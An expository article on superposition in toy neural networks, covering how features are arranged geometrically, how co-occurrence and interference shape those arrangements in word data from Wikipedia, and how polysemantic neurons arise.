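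The network thus filled the plane with four features, the most that fit without positive overlap, and added a fifth only when the data were sparser. It needed sparser data because a pentagon reconstructs inputs poorly when several features are active. For example, in the setting that is exact at full strength, suppose two features 144° apart are both active at strength 1. Each has a readout of 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so ReLU sets both outputs to zero. The absent feature between them receives 0.447 from each, less the bias of 0.447, and so appears in the output at 0.447.

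With two perpendicular pairs, two opposite features can also cancel when both are active, but the output never shows a feature that was absent from the input, and features from different pairs do not interfere. At a density of 0.2, two or more of five independent features are active on 26% of inputs. At a density of 0.1, this falls to 8%, and the benefit of storing the fifth feature outweighs the extra errors.

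### Half a dimension per feature

Elhage and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger network with 30 hidden dimensions and 400 equally important, equally sparse features. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions, since a stored feature has a squared length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

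As the data became sparser, this number stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of densities. On this second plateau, the features formed antipodal pairs. Half a dimension per feature means 60 features in 30 dimensions, which is the limit of 2m. A 61st feature would force some positive overlap and so cause errors on inputs where just one feature is active. The plateau is probably so wide because a feature beyond the limit is worth storing only when the data are considerably sparser.

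Elhage and colleagues then calculated each feature's own share of the dimensions:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1. In an antipodal pair, the sum is 1 + 1 and the share is 1/2. In a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 1.5 and the share is 2/5. The shares in the trained networks clustered at a few such values, each corresponding to a particular shape.

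| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. In the table, shapes with at least half a dimension per feature stay within the limit of 2m features and have no positive overlaps. Shapes with less than half a dimension per feature exceed the limit, so some of their overlaps must be positive.

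*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) later explained why the shares take such simple values. It proves that when the shares add up to the full number of dimensions, the features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. A feature's share is then the number of dimensions its group occupies divided by the number of features in that group.

The neat shapes may not carry over to other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought this part of their results was probably at least somewhat specific to the toy model. But the limit is geometric, so it holds for any set of directions.

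### When one feature is rarer than the others

All features in the 400-feature network were alike. Elhage and colleagues then returned to five equally important features in a plane, each with a density of 0.05, and varied the density of one. The other four directions moved away from that feature as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon changed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero.

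The change was abrupt because the losses of two arrangements cross at that point, as they do with two features on one dimension. Training often ended in the arrangement with the higher loss, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also plotted the discarded networks, which let them follow both loss curves past the crossing.

The errors in the table of pentagon settings give a rough idea of where the curves should cross. Let the four common features have density p and the rare one density r. If only one feature is ever active, a regular pentagon has an error of about 0.016 × (4p + r), and dropping the rare feature gives an error of r/3. The two are equal when the rare feature is about five times rarer than the others. When features are active together, the error increases more for the pentagon than for the pairs, which moves the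 crossing closer to the observed factor of 2.5.

A rare feature is a poor candidate for storage because it interferes with its neighbours' readouts and its own readout has to be protected from theirs, while leaving it out of the output seldom matters. Much larger networks show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues trained toy models with 10,000 features to find out how wide the hidden layer has to be before the network stores all of them.

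With 50 features active on an average input, narrow networks split the features into two groups. Features in one group had directions with lengths of order 1, and the others had almost none, even though all 10,000 were equally frequent and equally important. Networks with more dimensions stored more features, and above a critical width they stored every one. Up to a constant factor, Guo and colleagues estimate this width as

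m* ≈ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, their more detailed formula gives about 265 dimensions. That is some 38 features per dimension, far beyond the limit of two, so positive overlaps are everywhere in such a network.

The estimate comes from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it. The loss from dropping a feature is the same at every width. The loss from storing it falls as the layer gets wider, because the overlaps get smaller, and rises with the number of active features. Each stored feature also interferes with all the others. In the calculation, this doubles the critical width relative to the width at which storing or dropping a single feature, considered alone, would add the same loss.

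Even below the critical width, the networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues explain this by the same comparison as for two features on one dimension: storing one more rare, independent feature opposite an existing one adds less to the loss than dropping it does.

The large networks handle positive interference much as the pentagon does. Guo and colleagues model the interference on an absent feature as a random quantity centred on zero, so about half of it is positive. The best bias is negative and a few times larger in magnitude than the typical interference, and the directions are slightly longer than 1 to make up for the lost signal. According to Guo and colleagues, treating the interference as normally distributed overstates how much of it gets past the ReLU, but the predicted losses and numbers of stored features agreed well with the trained networks.

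Features that were not stored usually had negative biases as well. In the 20-feature network of 2022, the output for such features was their mean. When a feature has no direction and a negative bias, its output is always zero, and a small change in the bias does not alter it. The gradient is therefore zero, and training cannot raise the bias to the mean. The extra loss is negligible when features are rare.

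When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the networks stored the most frequent ones first and the rarest last. These networks needed more width to store every feature, although their loss was lower. Frequent features also took up a larger share of the dimensions and received less interference, just as the common feature in the plane gained space from its four neighbours. But with thousands of features, the fraction stored rose continuously with width until it reached one, whereas in the plane a feature's direction vanished in a single jump.

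## Features that never occur together, and features that always do

In the networks described so far with more than two features, the features were independent. If they are also equally frequent and equally important, the loss is the same whichever two of them form an antipodal pair. The choice of pair matters when some pairs of features occur together more often than others. An antipodal pair has a loss of q/3, where q is the probability that its two features occur together, so the loss is lowest for features that rarely do.

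In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of feature sets to find out how co-occurrence affects the arrangement of features. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all absent, depending on a single random draw, but each active feature has its own independent strength. Their example is an image classifier, in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. With some fixed probability, none is active. Otherwise, one feature, chosen at random, gets a strength between 0 and 1.

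The joint rate q is p for two features in the same correlated set, zero for two in the same anticorrelated set, and p² for two from different sets, because separate sets are independent.

### Four features in two dimensions

Four features can share a plane without positive overlap only if they form two antipodal pairs at right angles. The features can be paired in three ways, and how often different features occur together determines which pairing has the lowest loss.

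When the four features formed two mutually exclusive pairs, the trained networks put the members of each pair in opposite directions. This arrangement has zero loss at any density, even if one member of each pair is always active. Negative interference does harm only when both features are active, which never happens within an exclusive pair, and features from different pairs don't interfere because they are at right angles.

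When the four features formed two correlated pairs, the members of each pair ended up at right angles. With four features in the plane, each feature is therefore opposite a member of the other pair. The loss is 2p²/3, compared with 2p/3 if the members of each pair were opposite each other. At a density of p = 0.05, the two losses are 0.0017 and 0.033. Opposite features still cancel when both pairs are active, which happens on only one input in 400.

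The result for correlated pairs is good evidence that the networks use the ReLU. The sum of two rare correlated features varies almost seven times as much as their difference, so a linear network with two dimensions would keep the two sums and discard the differences. Prieto and colleagues point out that discarding the differences makes the two features of a pair indistinguishable. For exclusive pairs, a linear network would learn opposite directions too.

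The right angles between correlated partners could more easily arise by chance, however, because two of the three possible pairings produce them, whereas only one puts exclusive partners opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues show a few networks for each run and do not report how often each arrangement occurred.

### Larger sets and the octahedron

Another network also had twice as many features as dimensions, with two sets of ten correlated features and ten hidden dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular features can all be active at once without interfering with each other. If each feature's opposite is in the other set, the network exactly reconstructs any input where only one set is active. Errors then occur only on the rare inputs where both sets are active, because all ten antipodal pairs partly cancel.

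Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". They suggest that if real networks have the same structure, researchers could study one kind of input at a time as if there were no superposition, using standard methods such as principal component analysis.

The networks learned an octahedron when they represented two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. An octahedron's six corners lie at the ends of three perpendicular axes, and each axis held one feature from each set, at opposite corners. This arrangement has a loss of p², or 0.0025 at a density of 0.05. If one axis instead held two features from the first set, another two from the second, and the third the remaining two, the loss would be 2p/3 + p²/3, or 0.034.

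During training in this experiment, the loss fell in distinct stages, each with its own change in geometry. The network first learned a linear solution similar to principal component analysis, and the directions separated later. That order makes sense because the sum of three rare correlated features, scaled to length 1, varies about ten times as much as any direction perpendicular to it within the set, so learning the sum reduces the loss fastest.

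In the middle stages, some networks formed an antiprism, a shape made of two triangles twisted relative to each other, while others formed antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues describe the octahedron as a "strong attractor" because networks reached it in several ways.

### Why correlated features sit side by side

Three correlated pairs contain six features, too many to fit in a plane without positive overlap. The networks arranged them in a hexagon, with the two features in each pair adjacent, 60° apart. Sometimes a pair merged into a single direction, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to a failure of training in this run.

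A bias can explain why the partners overlap positively. Negative interference never causes more error than positive interference of the same size when the bias is zero, but it can when there is a bias and the two features always occur together.

Suppose two correlated features have an overlap of +0.5. When both are active, each raises the other's readout by half its own strength, or 0.25 on average. A bias of −0.25 cancels this average. When both are absent, the bias makes their readouts negative, and ReLU returns the correct value of zero.

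With an overlap of −0.5, each feature lowers the other's readout by 0.25 on average. Correcting this would take a bias of +0.25, which ReLU would let through whenever the features were absent, and rare features are absent from almost every input. A network can therefore correct for the average positive interference between partners with much less added error than for the average negative interference.

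The table gives the squared error on a correlated pair, summed over both features, when both are active and all other features are absent. The strengths are independent and uniformly distributed. The directions have length 1, except in the merged pair, where their squared length is 1/2.

| Angle between partners | Bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | −0.25 | 0.039 |
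| 0° (merged) | 0 | 0.083 |
| 120° | 0 | 0.125 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.167 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.333 |

With the bias, the errors match what Elhage and colleagues call the "order of preferences" for correlated features. Networks place these features at right angles if possible, close together if not, and merge them when there is too little room. Placing them in opposite directions gives the largest error. Without the bias, correlated features 60° apart would have a larger error than those 120° apart.

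In the hexagon, each feature also has a neighbour from another pair, again with an overlap of +0.5. When a pair is active, one member raises the neighbour's readout and the other lowers it. The net push is half the difference between their strengths, and the bias of −0.25 removes most of it. Including the remaining false activity, the total error is 0.042, half that of a merged pair. In a hexagon of independent features, a feature that is active alone has no partner to offset its push. This may partly explain why Elhage and colleagues did not see independent features form a hexagon.

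### When correlated features merge

Merging is not always a training failure. When Elhage and colleagues made the features in the three correlated pairs more frequent, more of the pairs merged.

| Approximate density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

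Merging a pair preserves the sum of the two features' strengths but loses the difference. Three merged pairs can point 120° apart, so that features from different pairs overlap only negatively. This matters more as density rises, because two pairs are more often active at once.

On inputs with two active pairs, the average squared error is about 0.43 if all pairs are merged and 0.59 for the hexagon with a bias of −0.25. The hexagon is better when only one pair is active. The two arrangements have equal loss at a density of about 0.2 when each case is weighted by how often it occurs. This estimate is rough because it compares two fixed arrangements and leaves out networks in which only some pairs have merged, but it falls within the range of densities where the trained networks changed from one arrangement to the other.

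### Later tests

Elhage and colleagues intended these runs to illustrate striking effects. The networks were small, the results are mostly pictures, and the features within a set occurred together either always or never. When two features sharing one dimension occur together only some of the time, the calculation predicts that they switch from opposite directions to a shared direction at q/p = 4/7, but none of these runs tests that prediction.

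Several outside researchers repeated other parts of the work in 2022, but they list no experiments on the correlated sets. The *Code Companion*, an independent notebook from 2024, recreates every plot in the paper by Elhage and colleagues, but its announcement includes no numbers on how consistently the arrangements appear.

Prieto and colleagues tested rates of co-occurrence between never and always, using 12 features arranged in a circle like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a point on the circle and made features near it likely to be active and distant ones unlikely. With their default settings, each feature is active on about 36% of inputs. When a feature is active, each of its neighbours is active about 70% of the time, and the feature on the opposite side is active about 1.5% of the time.

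These ReLU networks switched from a linear arrangement to antipodal pairs at six hidden dimensions, the smallest number that can hold 12 features without positive overlap. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions put features that rarely occurred together in opposite directions, and with 12 dimensions each feature had its own dimension.

This fits the two-feature calculation. The features in this experiment always have a strength of 1 when active, so the limit on q/p is 1/3 instead of 4/7. The rate for features on opposite sides of the circle is far below this limit, and the rate for neighbours is well above it. The experiment also shows that features can form antipodal pairs without being rare, as long as they are rarely active together.

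Elhage and colleagues also asked whether separately trained networks would group the same features together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured this in a different toy model in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress the input and then predict the class with the most evidence. They trained networks from different random starting weights and compared the angles between the class directions.

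The arrangements varied widely between networks when the classes were independent, less when the classes occurred in pairs, and hardly at all when the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often occurred together. The researchers looked for small changes to an input that made one network misclassify it, then tried the same changes on another network. On average, the changes also worked on the second network 5% of the time with independent classes, 33% with pairs and 98% with the circle. Each average covers 45 pairs of networks, which could come from as few as ten networks, so the comparisons may not be independent, but the differences between the averages are large.

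Stevinson and colleagues report that paired classes ended up at right angles, even with more than four classes in the plane. The 2022 networks put correlated features side by side in the same situation. The difference may come from the task. A network that has to identify the stronger of two classes must keep them apart, while one that minimizes squared error can mix them slightly with little increase in error. Stevinson and colleagues also used a linear decoder in their main experiments, so their results support an effect of co-occurrence on the arrangement but do not test the ReLU explanation.

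## Words from real text: when positive interference helps

Words in real text are far from independent. A Wikipedia passage that mentions "December" is more likely than most to mention "Christmas", and thousands of other words come in similar groups. Prieto and colleagues argue that in such data, interference from an active feature can help the network rebuild another feature that tends to occur with it, so it is incomplete to treat interference only as noise that a network should keep small and filter out with ReLU.

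They call such interference constructive because it brings the output closer to the correct value. Both positive and negative interference can be constructive. Positive interference can help when a feature is present and its readout would otherwise be too low, and negative interference can help by, for example, cancelling positive interference on an absent feature.

### The data and the networks

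Prieto and colleagues took their text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of these words occurred in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each word is a feature, with strength 1 if it occurs in the block and 0 otherwise. The resulting dataset has 1,621,198 blocks for training and 180,133 for validation.

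The network is the toy model, and a version without the ReLU is used for comparison. The records ignore word order and how often a word occurs in a block, so they are much simpler than what a language model represents. But the researchers know exactly what the features are, and the correlations between them come from real text.

### How other features can supply the signal

Suppose four words always occur together. A network can store all four on one dimension by giving each a weight of 1/2. Every squared length and every overlap is then 1/4. When the words are present, each readout gets 1/4 from the word itself and 3/4 from positive interference by the other three, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Without that interference, the output would be only 1/4.

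The same arrangement produces an error if one of the four words is missing. The other three raise the missing word's readout to 0.75, so the network outputs a word that is not in the input.

The best linear network extends this sharing to looser groups. It projects the data onto their m main principal components, and its bias lets it work with each feature's deviation from its mean. If x_i stands for that deviation and ε_i for the error that remains after reconstruction, Prieto and colleagues show that

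interference on feature i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

If the data vary along no more than m principal components, the error is zero. The interference is then proportional to the feature's true value and adds exactly the part of the signal that is missing because the feature's own direction is short. Absent words get an output of zero even without a ReLU. Real text only approximately meets this condition, so some error remains, including nonzero outputs for absent words.

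This explains why positive interference never helped in the calculations for independent features. Those calculations mostly assumed directions of length 1 and zero bias, so a present feature's readout was already correct and any push made it worse. Suppose instead that a present word would have a readout of r without interference, with r below 1. A positive push of size a changes the squared error from (1 − r)² to (1 − r − a)², which is smaller as long as a is less than 2(1 − r). A negative push increases the error.

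### Why narrow layers and weight decay favour sharing

The two ways of handling interference need different amounts of weight, measured by the sum of the features' squared lengths. This sum is about n in a network that stores n features at length 1 and filters the interference, and m in a projection onto m dimensions. For two features on one dimension, the sums were 2 and 1. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, they would be 10,000 and 200. The average squared length in the projection would then be 0.02, so on average only 2% of a word's signal would come from its own direction.

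Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, so it favours the solution with smaller weights overall. Whether this leads features to share directions depends on the data. In toy models with independent features, Liu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced superposition, presumably because without correlations to exploit, a network can only shrink its weights by storing fewer features.

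Narrow layers also favour projection because they have too few dimensions for filtering to cover every word. Two hundred dimensions can hold only 400 words without positive overlap, while 200 principal components carry some information about all 10,000.

### Twelve features around a circle

In the experiment with 12 features arranged in a circle, the ReLU networks switched from the linear arrangement to antipodal pairs at six hidden dimensions.

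With two dimensions, the best linear network spaces the 12 directions evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. Suppose five neighbouring features are active. The middle one has an output of 0.98, with 0.17 coming from its own direction, 0.46 from the other four and 0.36 from the bias. The absent feature on the opposite side of the circle has an output of −0.26, which a ReLU would set to zero. Positive interference therefore helps the features that are present, and negative interference falls on absent ones.

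We can use Prieto and colleagues' recipe for generating the data to estimate when antipodal pairs with ReLU become better than the best linear projection. The table compares the expected squared error of the two methods, summed over all 12 features. Features that do not fit into a pair are left at their means.

| Hidden dimensions | Linear projection | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
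| 3 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Storing features in pairs leaves out too many of them in a narrow layer, but at six dimensions all 12 fit. The estimate puts the crossing at five dimensions, slightly earlier than in the trained networks. This may be because the ReLU removes negative outputs, which gives a circle with a ReLU a lower loss than the linear projection in the table.

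Prieto and colleagues also arranged features along a figure of eight and over the surface of a sphere. The ReLU networks again resembled the linear ones at two and three dimensions but differed from them in wider layers.

### Clusters of related words

In the networks trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings had similar directions. Prieto and colleagues plotted the directions with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points to a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. With 200 hidden dimensions, the 4,000 most frequent words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

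These results match the prediction that narrow layers and weight decay favour sharing. They also held for a second collection of text, OpenWebText, and for two other methods of drawing the directions. But words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance formed clusters too, so similar directions do not mean that the network represents each word well.

Adding a word to a text, or removing it, changes that word's own readout by exactly ‖W_i‖², the squared length of the word's direction. If this number is 0.02, the readout is almost the same whether or not the word is present. The network can then estimate from the surrounding words how likely the word is, but it can barely detect the word itself.

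Larger blocks of text strengthened the sharing. As Prieto and colleagues put more lines into each block, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output.

### The same word in and out of context

To test whether interference helps individual words, Prieto and colleagues compared the output for a word in real text with its output when it was the only word in the input. "Christmas" on its own had an output of only 0.2. In 81% of the validation blocks that contained it, the other words brought the output closer to 1. "December" and "Day" were among the words that helped. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, the other words helped in every block that contained it.

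The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are more extreme cases. The network recovered more than half of their variance in real text but almost none when each word appeared alone. The same related words also occur in texts without "Beatles", where the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false activity.

An example with invented numbers shows the drawback of this bias. A word's direction has a squared length of 0.6, and two related words each overlap with it by 0.2. The table gives the word's output with and without a bias of −0.4.

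| Words in the input | Correct output | Output with zero bias | Output with bias −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word and both related words | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The word alone | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both related words, without the word | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The bias removes the false report in the last row but lowers the output in the other two. Let W, A and C be the numbers of inputs of the kinds shown in the first, second and third rows. The bias reduces the total squared error if C is greater than W + 3A, so it helps when the related words usually occur without the word. With the bias, positive interference raises the present word's output from 0.2 to 0.6.

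The asymmetry therefore still holds for absent words. But when a word is present and its feature is correlated with others and has a short direction or a negative bias, moderate positive interference reduces the error and negative interference increases it. The 2022 experiments on correlated pairs included a simple case of this, in which the directions of the paired features were 60° apart.

Elimadi's description of positive overlap as harmful is thus reasonable for independent features but too broad for correlated ones. A measure in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), by contrast, misses some harmful overlap. For features that are either on or off, with directions of length 1, it multiplies the overlap of two features by the probability that both are active, so it is zero for features that never occur together, whatever their overlap. In the toy model, a positive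 overlap between two such features still causes a false report whenever one of them is active, unless the bias removes it.

The comparison with isolated words probably overstates how much interference helps. A network may learn a negative bias just to offset the average interference in ordinary text. An input with a single word has no such interference, but the bias still applies, so the output is too low. The related words are better evidence because they push the readout of "Beatles" upward in the texts where it is likely to occur. "Christmas", "mbar" and "Beatles" are also selected examples, so they don't show how common the effect is across the vocabulary.

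A test on a network with 800 dimensions suggests that filtering remains important for most words. Prieto and colleagues checked whether a linear decoder could recover at least half of each word's variance. It could for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. About 89% of the words that the network represented this well therefore depended on the ReLU.

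The 522 words are not clear evidence of constructive interference either, because they number fewer than the 800 dimensions. Many could have nearly separate directions, which a linear decoder can read without constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues say the same network can make some words share directions, filter out interference for others and give the most frequent words almost their own dimensions, but they do not have a full mathematical account of when each method dominates.

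### Months in a circle

Month names co-occur in a simple pattern in Wikipedia. For example, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". In a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions, the main principal components of the twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order, as did those of the data. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

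Seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with, so "December" raises the readout of "Christmas". If a text lists all twelve months but does not contain "Christmas", the months' contributions nearly cancel and the network does not output "Christmas". Negative interference from the summer months is constructive here because it offsets the positive interference from "December".

As the hidden layer became wider, the months moved towards right angles to each other and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept an ordered arrangement at widths where the months had already lost theirs. This fits the earlier results, where frequent features were the first to gain space.

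The circle does not depend on a ReLU. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives it for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that simple models learn from co-occurrence to represent words. These models do not have to indicate which words are absent, so positive overlap isn't penalized as it is in the toy model. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the components of their embeddings vary as sines and cosines of the time of year, and the two largest components form a circle.

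Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the eleven months other than May still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and their co-occurrence with the months was enough to recover the calendar. The overlap between two features can therefore reflect both how often they occur together and which other words they occur with. The q/p rule for a single pair leaves out those other words.

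Circles and maps can also arise without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a number such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. A network that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113 uses sines and cosines to do so, so the numbers appear in a circle even though every pair of them occurs together equally often.

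They tested the idea by training another network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not produce a map. A linear decoder still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the decoder's training, explaining 98% of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the city representations that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part.

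## Features that share a neuron: harmless collisions and learned inhibition

In the toy model, rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change any output, so the individual numbers in the hidden layer, its neurons, have no special role. In many other networks, neurons do have a special role, for example because each has its own activation function. It then makes sense to ask which features a neuron responds to. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

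Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by the network having more features than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) describes another cause, which can occur even when the network has more neurons than features. Random starting weights can place two features on the same neuron, and if their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, ReLU removes the pressure that would otherwise separate them.

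### Two features that land on one neuron

An earlier post on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, sets out the model. It is a version of the toy model without biases and with at least as many neurons, m, as features, n. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also penalizes the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer, which is known as L1 regularization. With only feature i active, the hidden layer is just W_i, so the loss is

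L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_j ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ]

where j runs over the features other than i, W_ik is the weight of feature i on neuron k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls every direction towards length 1. The second is the interference term, and it changes W_i at each training step in proportion to

−4 Σ_j ReLU(W_i·W_j) W_j

Only features with a positive overlap contribute to this sum. Suppose two features share only one neuron, with weights a and c, so their overlap is ac. If both weights are positive, training shrinks a in proportion to ac² and c in proportion to a²c. For a = 0.8 and c = 0.6, these values are about 0.29 and 0.38, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. If the weights have opposite signs, ac is negative and ReLU returns zero. A small change in either weight doesn't change that output, so the gradient is zero and neither weight changes.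 The post calls the first case a malign collision and the second a benign one.

The outcome is easy to calculate if neither feature has any weight on another neuron. Without the penalty, the loss for a pair with the same sign is

(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c² = 1 + (1 − a² − c²)²

The lowest possible loss is 1, and any two weights whose squares add up to 1 achieve it. The penalty breaks this tie because the sum a + c is smallest when one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so the neuron ends up representing only one feature. A different neuron can still represent the other feature if it has some weight left there.

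When the two weights have opposite signs, the loss drops to zero at 1 and −1, an antipodal pair on a single neuron. Giving the second feature its own neuron would also bring the loss to zero, with the same penalty, so separating the two features has no advantage.

### How many neurons end up shared

The post predicts the number of shared neurons from the starting weights. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The two features in a pair have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m.

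For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons when the network has 256 neurons, and 4 when it has 4,096. In experiments across this range, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. All the trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1.

With only 256 neurons, three or more features often start on the same neuron, and the formula does not account for this. The formula probably still works because a feature that loses a collision moves elsewhere. Each neuron has one positive and one negative place. If the features end up at random among these 2m places, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), which is again close to n²/4m.

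Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent this kind of sharing. With 256 features, it takes about 16,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of shared neurons to one. As a more efficient remedy, the post suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy specializes in one feature.

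### The role of regularization and noise

Without the penalty, the hidden layer could rotate freely, as in the original toy model. Every neuron would then have some weight for every feature, and any two feature directions would only need to be at least 90° apart.

The penalty concentrates each feature on a single neuron. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, whereas the term that favours length 1 pushes large weights up more strongly than small ones. Leaving out a constant factor, a weight grows only if its size is above

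λ / (1 − ‖W_i‖²)

With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the direction's length approaches 1, more weights fall below the threshold and shrink to zero. The weight that started largest is usually the last one left.

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also lead features to share a neuron. Noise is known to make activity sparse in ReLU networks, because a neuron whose input is far below zero still outputs zero when noise shifts that input a little.

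The post's experiments never activated two features together. A commenter predicted that far fewer neurons, perhaps none, would be shared if features sometimes occurred together. An opposite pair causes errors when both features are active, but the penalty may still keep them on the same neuron. If one feature's direction turns by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron, the error on these inputs falls only in proportion to φ², while the penalty rises in proportion to φ. The pair would therefore be stable once formed. Activating features together could reduce sharing mainly by separating them earlier in training, when each still has weight on many neurons.

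So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that a network has run out of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that showing superposition would also require evidence that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover more features than there are neurons.

### Neurons with their own ReLU

The neurons in this model are plain sums, so they can be negative. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for one of two opposite features, so it cannot store both this way. A neuron whose activation function can output negative values might partly do so.

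ReLU neurons can still share features if they work in groups. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the toy model and trained it with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each density and kept the one with the lowest loss. At densities from about 0.2 to 0.5, three features had their own neurons and the other two neurons shared three more features, which lay along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

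Suppose the weights are exactly these numbers and the first of the three features has a bias of −1. When the second feature is active at strength 1, the negative weight keeps the second neuron off, so the hidden layer is (1, 0). The three readouts are 1 − 1 = 0, 1 and −1, and the output ReLU sets the last to zero. The negative weights therefore keep one neuron off and also push an absent feature's readout below zero. When the first feature is active, both neurons are on and the readouts are 2 − 1 = 1, 0 and 0. The model reconstructs each of the three features correctly when it is active alone at full strength.

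Training can also produce polysemantic ReLU neurons when there are plenty of neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at once. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two.

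Most of these polysemantic neurons responded to most features, so they were not collisions between just two. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out positive interference from the compressed input, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues could make networks highly monosemantic by starting the biases near −1 and letting them decay until the neurons began to respond. When a feature had two neurons, the pair could distinguish strong readouts, which probably came from the feature itself, from weak ones, which were probably interference.

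The losses were not equal on every task. When the same kind of network had to output the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues also used absolute values to test whether a network can compute with features that share neurons. In this experiment, an active feature has a strength between −1 and 1, and the correct output is its absolute value. The input and output weights are separate, and both the hidden neurons and the outputs have a ReLU.

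Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons. The hidden neurons have no biases, so a neuron that reads one feature is active on only one side of zero and cannot follow |x| on the other. Two neurons are enough because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 0.7, the first term is 0.7 and the second is 0. If x is −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. A network trained with three features and six neurons learned this solution, apart from differences in scale. The scale can differ because doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the result unchanged.

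The next networks had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features without sharing. At densities of 1 and 0.3, each neuron served one feature. At 0.1, a few neurons served more than one, and at 0.001 all of them were highly polysemantic.

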